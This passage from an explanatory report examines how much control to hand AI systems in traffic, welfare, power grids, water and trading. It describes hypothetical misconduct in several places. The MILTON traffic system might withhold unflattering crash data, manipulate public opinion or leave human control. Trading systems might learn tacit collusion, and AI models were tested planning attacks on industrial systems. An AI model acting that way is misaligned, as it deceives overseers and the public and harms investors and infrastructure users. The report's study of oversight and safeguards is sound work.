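2. The plan does not reach the controllers, so nobody checks it against a rule that keeps heavy traffic away from the suburb's hospital.
3. On Monday night the lorries move. The controllers' screens show the motorway flowing well.
4. On Wednesday, residents' complaints reach the controllers. By now hauliers have rebuilt their schedules around the new route, and reversing the decision will cost money.

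In this case, the controllers lost their veto because they never saw what they could have vetoed. MILTON pursued its goal without resisting anyone. A fairly easy remedy is to withhold permission for MILTON to carry out a plan until a separate system confirms that the controllers have received it.

The method is good at finding pathways like this one, and it can be used before anybody builds the system, as the same group has also done for an imagined combat aircraft. But it does not estimate probabilities. Of the 363 risks, 21 involve the system leaving human control, which does not mean there is a 6% chance of that happening. The total also depends on how finely the analysts divide the information. Splitting "traffic status" into speeds and queue lengths, for example, would have raised the count without any change in the actual danger.

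The analysis also rests heavily on judgement. The same people invented MILTON, drew its links and decided what would happen if each link broke, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the team checked the results. Some of their inferences are large leaps. For example, the team concludes that if MILTON's objectives do not reach the part that runs the system, MILTON may choose its own functions and perhaps leave human control. It might equally stop or continue with its earlier objectives.

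The method's biggest gap is that it models missing information but not false information, which can be worse. Controllers may notice an empty screen, but plausible wrong numbers look normal. McLean and colleagues do consider that MILTON might withhold crash figures that make it look bad. They leave out cyberattacks and recommend separate research on them. A city that used this method would need to go through the links again and ask what happens if each one carries false information.

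The 73 public relations risks are the most original part of the study. If complaints never reach MILTON, or the public never hears how it has performed against its goals, people may stop trusting the system even if the roads are as safe as before, and a government may then switch it off. McLean and colleagues also worry about what MILTON might do to win people over. It reaches cyclists and pedestrians mainly through apps, news and social media, and it could use these to campaign against human drivers. It could also lobby for higher insurance premiums on ordinary cars, or make the roads worse for them. Such a campaign might save lives, but a public system would still be manipulating the public, and crash counts would not reveal it.

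### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested an AI system for selecting welfare applications to investigate and had to abandon it, even though it could not physically hurt anyone. When residents apply for welfare, caseworkers send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a narrow AI model that would replace caseworkers in choosing which applications to investigate. Officials hoped it would lead to fewer, better-targeted investigations and projected that it would save €2.4 million a year.

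Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 data points, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score, and it sent anyone above 0.56 to an investigator. The city left out gender, nationality and age, but other data can still correlate with them. Lighthouse Reports, which investigates welfare algorithms in several countries, obtained these results for the original model:

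| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Most of the table suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants. Yet a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The measures can conflict because

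wrong share of flags = wrongly flagged share of group / flagged share of group

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigation. But if that share is equal and the model flags one group more often, the proportion of flagged people who were wrongly flagged must differ between the groups. More data will not remove this conflict between the two measures, so somebody has to make a political decision about which unfairness matters more.

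The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants who had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the reverse among applicants who had not needed investigation. Most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, among others, approved the project.

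The people Smart Check would score objected to it. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop several data points, including age. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the model was disproportionate. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to begin the pilot.

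During the 2023 pilot, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at identifying those who warranted investigation. Its bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports could explain the excess flags more easily than the reversal. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population, so the threshold for flagging was probably too low. A higher threshold would have fixed the excess.

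Chance may partly explain why the model wrongly flagged more women than men. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, 22% more. Even if it treated both alike, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one pilot in twelve. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. Without that comparison, nobody could say how the old process would have treated these people. The project manager wanted another year of tests, but that would have meant investigating more real applicants on the basis of a model that had shown no benefit. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

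Loek Berkers, a data scientist on Amsterdam's welfare pilot, objects that ending it was a choice to return to a biased process. He has a point, because the city's own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times. The evidence justified ending the pilot, but the city should have examined its caseworkers' decisions as closely as the model's.

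### Surveillance and the right to appeal

A signal controller needs a count of waiting vehicles but doesn't need to identify their owners. City cameras can collect far more than that count. *当科学之夜遇上智能交通* (翁 and 程, 2026) reports that cameras in Hangzhou now reconstruct vehicles' routes and detect traffic violations, and that drones in the surrounding province gather evidence of offences. A city that installs such cameras to shorten queues can later use them for policing without buying new equipment. McLean and colleagues expect that MILTON would need widespread monitoring to meet its goals, and they question how much monitoring people would accept. The city can limit monitoring, for example by having each camera count vehicles, delete the images and send on only the totals.

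People can contest a decision only if they know about it. In an earlier inquiry, Lighthouse Reports found that few of the welfare recipients under investigation in Rotterdam realised that a system had scored them on factors such as their mental health history and the languages they spoke. Even for a well-informed applicant, an appeal may overturn a refusal but cannot undo a home visit or the weeks spent without money.

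The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. A right of appeal is still worth having because appeals correct mistakes. But cities should not treat the number of successful appeals as an error rate. People who have little money or time, or who speak little Dutch, may accept a wrong decision without complaint, so the groups a model treats worst could file the fewest appeals.

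### Oversight for signals and for decisions about people

Amsterdam described Smart Check as purely advisory. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists three human steps after a flag: one employee checks whether the case deserves investigation, another investigates, and a third makes the final decision. These steps safeguard against a wrongful refusal but do much less against a needless investigation, which only the first step can prevent. For decisions about individuals, the delegation level should therefore be set for every step that can burden someone, not only the last.

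The EU AI Act's oversight duties will apply to many of these systems, but they do not say how a city should divide the work. A reasonable division is:

| Delegation level | Signal timing | Decisions about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Engineers compare each plan with a simple rule such as Max Pressure and try it at a few junctions | Caseworkers record their own view before they see the score, and the city tests both for bias |
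| Acts after approval | Staff approve the rules and limits for a district, since they cannot review every change | A named official approves each investigation or refusal, with time to read the file |
| Acts under supervision, with a veto | Operators can restore the old timings at once, and separate equipment enforces minimum greens | Only favourable or easily reversed decisions, such as renewing a parking permit |
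| Acts unsupervised | Only small adjustments, with audits of waiting times for pedestrians and buses as well as cars | Only approvals under clear rules, with random audits; never refusals, penalties or investigations |

The two columns differ at the veto level because a failure to respond has different consequences in each. If an operator misses a poor signal plan, traffic is slow until somebody notices, but a wrongful refusal that an official misses takes effect, and the person refused may not know why. Emergency dispatch concerns one patient and leaves little time, so it needs its own arrangement. The system could send the nearest free ambulance immediately while a dispatcher checks the choice and redirects the crew if necessary.

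A city can also choose tasks in which mistakes do less harm. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, suggested an algorithm that looks for residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It might be as inaccurate as Smart Check, but anyone it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

Elected representatives should vote before a city gives a system more authority, and they need evidence that outsiders can check. Amsterdam did better than most cities at providing it. It released Smart Check's code and documents in response to a records request and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. But it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results because it could no longer recreate the split between training and test data. The register entry, last changed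 in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model selects cases better than staff do, and does not mention that the pilot found otherwise.

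## Electricity and water supply

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to match demand second by second. If they don't, or if the voltage strays too far, equipment disconnects automatically, and a whole country can lose power before anyone in the control room has worked out why. Other grid problems, such as a shortage of power lines, build up over years. How fast a process can go wrong largely determines what an AI system controlling it could usefully do and whether people could stop it.

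### Four timescales on a grid

Protection acts within milliseconds, so engineers exercise all their control over relays in advance, by choosing the settings.

Frequency control takes seconds. Large generators across Europe turn in step and produce alternating current at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). When a power station fails, the others make up the shortfall from the energy of their own spinning machinery, which slows them down. The frequency starts to fall at a rate of

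*f*₀ · Δ*P* / (2 · *H* · *S*)

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the lost generation, *S* is the capacity of the connected machines and *H* is the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply full output. Take an isolated grid with 30 GW of machines and an *H* of five seconds. If it loses 1 GW, the frequency falls by a sixth of a hertz each second and would reach 49 Hz in about six seconds. At that point Spain's automatic scheme disconnects customers to save the rest of the grid, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the company that runs the Spanish transmission grid. Turbine controls and batteries normally stop the fall well before that.

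In dispatch, which takes minutes to hours, operators decide which power stations run, how much electricity crosses the border and which lines stay connected. Planning takes days to years and includes the next day's schedule, maintenance and new lines.

| Layer | Time available | What a general AI system could do | Where people can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Calculate relay settings in advance | Before the fault, by checking the settings |
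| Frequency control | Seconds to minutes | Propose how much reserve to hold | Before the fault, and again once automatic reserves have steadied the frequency |
| Dispatch | Minutes to hours | Recommend or carry out switching and schedules | Before each action, if the process leaves enough time |
| Planning | Days to years | Draft studies and find conflicts between plans | Throughout |

Voltage control doesn't fit into one row because some power stations adjust voltage automatically within seconds, while other equipment may need an operator to switch it on. This difference mattered a great deal in the April 2025 blackout in Spain.

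### The Iberian blackout

Just after 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. No AI system caused the blackout, but it is a hard case for AI control because the grid went from apparently normal operation to total collapse in less than 90 seconds.

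The cause was excessive voltage. Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends partly on reactive power, which is the flow of some energy back and forth between the power stations and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and equipment, without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltage tends to rise at those times. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

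A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated. This is their sequence, from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the association of European transmission operators, with further details from POWER Magazine:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate, mainly on the Iberian Peninsula |
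| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation runs between distant parts of the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects in several provinces |
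| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

The operators stopped both oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Many renewable plants then made the rise worse, because Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A solar plant that absorbs 20 units at full output absorbs only 10 at half output, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs it to absorb more.

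Each disconnection made the next more likely. According to Red Eléctrica, the plant near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, and when it disconnected, the local voltage rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, and some plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kV. Other plants disconnected at voltages where the rules required them to stay connected.

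The automatic defences worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Their designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation, so the defences disconnected customers as the frequency fell. But disconnecting customers raises the voltage, which was already too high. An AI controller that misjudged the threat could make the same mistake faster.

### What an AI operator could have changed

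Only 27 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the collapse. An operator could hardly have diagnosed the problem in that time, and a language model that reasons for a minute would also have been too slow. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. ENTSO-E reports that operators could not connect the remaining reactors in time because they had to switch them manually. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage. A simple controller without AI could connect a reactor whenever the voltage passes a threshold, and the panel recommends automatic control.

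Red Eléctrica (2025) disputes how much the reactors could have done, arguing that they are static and so cannot replace the continuous adjustment that certain power stations were supposed to provide. This is a fair point about fast voltage swings, since a reactor is either connected or not. But the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More equipment that adjusts automatically, and rules that make generators use the equipment they have, would probably have helped more than a more capable operator.

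An AI adviser would have had a better chance in the ten minutes before 12:32. The control room had decided to start another gas-fired plant to help steady the voltage, but that plant needed an hour and a half to start. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, asks why operators did not turn to fast-starting hydroelectric plants. Spain has around 20 GW of hydroelectric capacity, and many of the plants had disconnected from the grid that morning for market reasons. An AI system with live data could have listed every plant that could help within ten minutes. It is uncertain whether enough of them could have started in time, and the public reports do not show whether operators tried to use them. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with a stake in who gets the blame, paid for EPRI's review.

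EPRI also counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of the direct-current link to France. The simulations that control rooms use to detect danger typically run every five to fifteen minutes, so operators who switch this quickly can be relying on outdated warnings. An AI system could rerun the simulation after every action. But if it also had permission to switch, it could act again before the new simulation finished, as the operators may have done. Its permissions should therefore make it wait for a new simulation before it switches again, except in emergencies that engineers have defined in advance.

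A faster simulation helps only if the model of the grid is accurate. Spain's grid operators had little visibility of rooftop solar panels, and many plants had protection settings that did not match the rules. EPRI describes a 2023 blackout in Brazil that cut off power to about 30 million people. The operator had inaccurate models of how solar and wind plants behave and did not know the grid was at risk. An AI system that reasoned perfectly from such a model would reach the same wrong conclusion, and might explain it persuasively.

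An AI planner could have helped most on the night before the blackout. Red Eléctrica had scheduled two power stations to control voltage in the south-west, but one of them reported on the night of 27 April that it was unavailable, and nobody scheduled a replacement. According to EPRI, Spain began the day of the blackout with the fewest large voltage-controlling generators recorded in 2025. An AI planner could have detected the gap, simulated the next day without the missing plant and proposed a substitute, and a person would have had hours to check the proposal. The blackout might still have happened, because Red Eléctrica also says that generators already running did not absorb the reactive power they should have.

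Replaying that morning's data may not be a fair way for a utility to test an AI system. The training data of a general model built since then probably includes the investigation reports, so the model could recommend more reactors simply by reproducing their findings. A fairer test would use unpublished near-misses, or simulated days in which a different fault develops, and would include days when switching in more reactors is a mistake.

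### Google's cooling controller

DeepMind and Google's controller for data-centre cooling, announced in 2018, is an early example of an AI system with direct control of industrial equipment inside fixed bounds. It was a narrow system, designed to use less energy while keeping the servers cool. An earlier version only recommended changes, which staff carried out, and it cut the cooling systems' energy use by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Staff found that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could make the changes itself.

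Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain how it worked. Every five minutes:

1. The AI system in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how possible combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, along with any that broke safety constraints written by the data-centre operators.
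4. It sent the best remaining actions to the data centre.
5. The local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the plant would return smoothly to its older rule-based controls. The plant switched automatically to a neutral state if the AI system broke a safety constraint. The local check resembles an independent limiter, though Gamble and Gao don't say whether it used separate sensors. If both checks relied on the same faulty thermometer, they could both approve a dangerous command.

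Google reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, as training data accumulated. The company measured its own product against past performance, so some of the gain may have had other causes. Gamble and Gao say they kept the system within a narrow operating range for safety, which meant giving up some savings. A utility should expect to make the same trade-off.

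The design would suit many pumps and heating systems, where conditions change slowly and the old controls can take over, but it would suit fast grid control much less. A controller that took readings every five minutes would have had about a 9% chance of taking any between the Granada disconnection and the collapse. A grid also has no neutral state that is safe in all conditions. On 28 April, leaving everything as it was would have let the voltage keep rising.

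### Water treatment and supply

Water utilities usually have more time than electricity utilities to respond to a failure, because they can store water. Suppose a town uses 1,000 cubic metres an hour and has 12,000 cubic metres in an uphill tank. If its treatment plant stops, the town has about 12 hours of supply, and the crew can investigate before taps run dry.

Some water processes are too fast for people to control. If a valve suddenly stops water that was moving at one metre a second, the pressure in a steel main can jump by about ten bar, enough to burst a weak pipe. The surge travels at roughly 1,000 metres a second, so in a two-kilometre main it takes four seconds to reach the far end and return. Taking much longer than this to close the valve reduces the surge. An independent limiter can enforce a minimum closing time whatever the AI system commands.

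Operators have minutes or hours to correct a chemical dosing error, but only if somebody notices it. At a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, adding one kilogram of chlorine an hour gives a dose of one milligram a litre. If the utility installs a pump that can deliver no more than three kilograms an hour, no command can push the dose above three milligrams a litre at that flow. But if the flow falls to 300 cubic metres an hour at night, the same pump could deliver ten milligrams a litre, twice the World Health Organization's guideline value for drinking water. The device that limits the dose therefore needs its own flow meter, so that it can lower the pump's maximum rate when the flow falls.

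Too little chlorine is harder to guard against than too much, because a limiter can only block commands. Standard laboratory tests for *E. coli* take about a day because the bacteria have to grow, and people may have drunk the water by then. Continuous chlorine sensors with a separate alarm warn earlier. A general AI system could reasonably plan pumping for cheap electricity, look for leaks and advise on dosing, while a simple controller keeps the chlorine within range.

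### Where utilities use AI now

Most AI in operational technology is narrow. CISA and its partner agencies describe predictive models that detect equipment faults, forecast maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Some controllers run small trained models locally. Utilities typically use language models in their business offices, sometimes on data exported from the control network.

Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme, funds AI to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up the studies a new power plant needs before it can connect to the grid. The connection studies are the easiest of these tasks to hand over, because engineers can check them before construction begins. Real-time support needs more caution, because operators have little time to guard against automation bias.

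### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners published voluntary guidance organised under four principles.

"Understand AI" covers the risks and staff training. The agencies warn most clearly that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also worry that false alarms will distract operators and that staff will lose the ability to run equipment manually. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

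"Consider AI use in the OT domain" advises owners to ask whether an established tool would do the job before buying something more complex. In its invented example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying, the company sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. Owners should also make vendors disclose the AI in their products, ask whether it can run without a constant internet connection, and keep the power to switch it off. Without these safeguards, a utility can acquire an AI system through a routine equipment upgrade without having decided to delegate anything.

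"Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks" covers responsibility and testing. Owners should test AI systems on separate equipment first, then on realistic systems that include actual hardware, and only then in live service. They should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly written for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires.

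In their principle on oversight and failsafes, the agencies ask owners to list every AI component, log each component's inputs and outputs under its own identity, and plan how to bypass it. They would limit active control by AI when no human is in the loop. They prefer that the control network send data out to the AI system without giving the system a standing connection back in.

This is sound advice for tools that analyse data, but the agencies define safety as physical safety, and it isn't obvious which grid decisions count as safety decisions. Disconnecting a reactor at 12:10 on 28 April was an ordinary response to low voltage, but twenty minutes later it had helped to leave Spain without enough protection against high voltage. A utility that keeps language models away from decisions labelled "safety" could still let one make the routine choices that use up its safety margin. It would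 do better to judge each command by the worst result it could plausibly have if sent at the worst time.

Keeping a human in the loop also has limits here. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### Certified operators in North America

NERC, the body that sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, requires grid companies to staff their real-time control positions with people who hold its certificate. Its glossary defines a system operator as an individual. On a plain reading, an AI system can advise the operator or act under their direction but cannot replace them.

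A certified operator who approves every AI recommendation satisfies the staffing rule but has only formal control of the grid. The certification examination would therefore need to cover how AI tools fail and how to work without them. North America has a common examination to which such questions could be added, but European grid operators have no shared training and certification requirement, according to EPRI, and some rely entirely on on-the-job training.

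### Oversight at each delegation level

The main safeguards have to change as a utility gives an AI system more authority. A reasonable minimum for a grid or water company would be:

| Delegation level | Network connection | Limiter | Fallback drills | What the utility reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Data leaves the control network; nothing from the AI system enters | Existing protection | Crews regularly work without the advice | Dangerous recommendations, including rejected ones |
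| Acts after approval | A gateway passes only the exact command an operator approved | Bounds on each command | Crews plan and send commands by hand | Any mismatch between approved and sent commands |
| Acts under supervision, with a veto | The gateway also restricts which equipment the system can reach | Bounds on the number and speed of commands | Unannounced takeovers, some at night | Vetoes, and harmful actions that nobody vetoed in time |
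| Acts unsupervised | Local connection only, with no internet access | Narrow bounds, enforced with separate sensors | Automatic return to the old controls, tested on the working plant | Every blocked command and every failed return |

When an AI system only gives advice, a link that physically carries data in one direction, out of the control network, can protect that network almost completely. Once the system can send commands, separation matters more but is harder to maintain, because the utility has to open a path inwards that an attacker may find. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports tests in which the security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three produced a workable plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while the strongest American model that anyone can download did so in 5.2%. Frenos sells security products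 and did not name the models. Its tests supplied information about the targets and covered only planning, not real break-ins. Still, even a failed attack can disrupt industrial equipment that reacts badly to unexpected traffic, so a utility should open as few paths as it can.

Fallback drills should include a blackout. When engineers tried to restart the Spanish grid region by region, several attempts failed, and some telephone systems at distribution companies and power stations stopped working. The expert panel recommends realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years, and communications that can run for 24 hours without public networks. An AI system in a distant data centre may be unreachable during a blackout, so the restart plan has to work without it. Three years is also too long between drills for a utility that replaces its AI model every few months. It should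 hold a drill for each replacement, because the new model can change what the crew has to take over.

Existing reporting rules could miss many AI failures. NERC's cybersecurity standards require companies to report a serious cyber incident within an hour of identifying it, but an AI system's mistaken command may not count as one because it isn't an attack. Regulators should ask for reports of near-misses as well. On the morning of the Spanish blackout, two railway transformers near Zaragoza disconnected as the voltage climbed shortly after 11:00, and Red Eléctrica later called this a possible prelude to what happened at other substations. The panel now recommends investigating unexpected disconnections of generators even when nothing else goes wrong. Blocked AI commands would be worth investigating too, since one may be the only warning before a bad command gets through.

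Liability for an accident will be difficult to settle afterwards if it was not settled beforehand. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout left it to national authorities to assign blame. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica maintains it "did not fail", and Red Eléctrica's own account faults the generators. An AI developer would add another party with its own lawyers and records. The utility should therefore remain liable to its customers whatever the AI system did, and agree with the developer in advance on what it can recover from the developer and who keeps the logs. The panel wants grid companies to be able to supply investigators with standardised data within 24 hours of a major event, and a contract could hold the AI developer to the same deadline.

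## Trading, banking and financial supervision

Years before language models existed, stock exchanges let computer programs trade without anyone approving each order. Finance therefore has a detailed history, which most utilities lack, of automatic systems that had real authority and failed while trading at full speed. The controls developed after those failures work quite well for a single firm, but much less well when many firms' systems react to one another.

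AI has four main uses in finance, and each has reached a different delegation level.

| Use | Delegation level in late 2026 | What a serious error does |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Narrow programs act unsupervised within limits; general agents mostly advise or do small, supervised tasks | The firm loses millions in minutes and moves prices for everyone |
| Credit and customer decisions | Narrow scoring models often decide alone; agents handle customer requests and fraud alerts, with varying authority | A household loses a loan, or a thief gets the money |
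| A bank's own risk management | Mostly advice and monitoring | Nobody sees a danger until the losses arrive |
| Supervision by authorities | Advice, because statutes give the formal powers to officials | A failing bank escapes notice, or a false alarm harms a sound one |

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects this "bounded autonomy" to continue in the near term, with agents working as supervised co-pilots, monitors and constrained parts of the trading process. Surveys can overstate how far adoption has progressed. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52% of financial respondents reported using agents, but more than half of those were only running pilots, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

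### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in software that used no AI. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

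Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

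In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of Knight Capital's eight order-routing servers but missed the last. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an older function called Power Peg. When the market opened, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which began sending child orders (the smaller orders used to fill a customer's order) with no signal to make it stop. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

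Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute on average, so a five-minute reaction would have cost about $50 million. These figures are approximate because the total loss also depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions.

Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before it cost anything. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the e-mails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

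Knight's staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because those servers began to run Power Peg too. An AI agent might have diagnosed the fault sooner, but one with permission to change live code could also have made the same wrong repair within seconds. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An agent that maintains trading software should be allowed to disconnect it at any time, but should need approval to change it while it is still trading.

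### Controls on orders, firms and exchanges

A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the market. The account where Knight's unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to any system that could block orders. Knight's total position, counting purchases and sales together, grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so at that rate it would have passed the limit in the first second. Even a firm-wide limit of $200 million, if it had automatically blocked further orders, would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $14 million.

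US law already required such controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have a plainly wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. Knight had reviewed its compliance by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. A bank that writes a safety case for an AI system can easily repeat this mistake if it starts from its safeguards rather than from the ways the system could do harm. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first charges under the rule, according to SEC (2013).

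The SEC also noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check is easy to run and can detect a fault without identifying its cause, since 212 orders in and millions out cannot be right. It would not work for an AI agent that decides for itself what to buy, because there is no customer order to compare with. The agent's owner has to rely on an independent limiter that restricts the agent's total position, its prices and the number of orders it can send each second.

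A kill switch cancels pending orders and blocks new ones, but the firm still holds its existing positions. Suppose an agent buys $500 million of shares and is about to sell futures to protect the firm against a fall in prices. If someone stops it before it sells them, the firm carries the full risk of that fall. The fallback for a trading agent is therefore a human trader on duty who can see what the agent holds and why, and who has practised taking over its positions.

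Exchanges have circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. In the US, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Individual shares have their own price bands. An index-based breaker would have done little about Knight, because its trades were pushing some shares up and others down, and much of their effect on an index would have cancelled out. A pause gives people time to think, but a trader who expects one has a reason to sell before it starts.

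### Harm that builds up between firms

Limits on each firm can cause the harm. Suppose many funds each hold $100 million of shares, $90 million of them bought with borrowed money, and their risk rules cap holdings at ten times the fund's own money. If prices fall by 1%, each fund has $99 million of shares and $9 million of its own money, so it must sell $9 million of shares to meet the cap.

Let *L* be the cap and let *k* be the percentage by which prices fall when the funds sell 1% of their holdings. Each fall then causes another that is about (*L* − 1)·*k* times as large, and the total is roughly

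total fall = first fall / (1 − (*L* − 1)·*k*)

With *k* at 0.05, the 1% fall grows to 1.8%. With *k* at 0.12, each fall is bigger than the one before, so the formula no longer applies and prices drop until new buyers appear. Every fund obeys its limit in both cases. Buyers need time to arrive, so *k* tends to be higher when everyone sells at once. Agents that all respond within the same second could therefore turn a contained fall into one that keeps growing.

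Trading systems could also harm investors by learning to collude. Take two AI systems that quote prices at which they will buy and sell a share, and earn the spread between the two prices. If both keep their spreads wide, each earns $10,000 a day. If both narrow them, each earns $4,000. One that undercuts the other earns $16,000 for a day, but its rival then narrows its own spread for good. If a system values each day's profit at *δ* times the profit of the day before, keeping the spread wide pays when

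10,000 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 16,000 + 4,000·*δ* / (1 − *δ*), so *δ* ≥ 0.5

Almost any trading firm values tomorrow's profit at more than half of today's, so two competing trading systems could both keep their spreads wide to protect later profits. They could do this without exchanging a message. Each might try a narrow spread, find that its profit drops soon afterwards, and learn to leave the spread wide. Investors would pay more for every trade, but a prosecutor looking for an agreement between the firms would not find one.

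Collusion is harder in real markets than in the example, because there are usually more than two traders, orders are often anonymous, and a newcomer can undercut everybody. An exchange could still test for it by running several firms' systems together in a simulator, since testing each one alone would not reveal it. The exchange would force one system to narrow its spread and watch whether the others punish it and later return to wide spreads.

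### Whether AI makes financial crises worse

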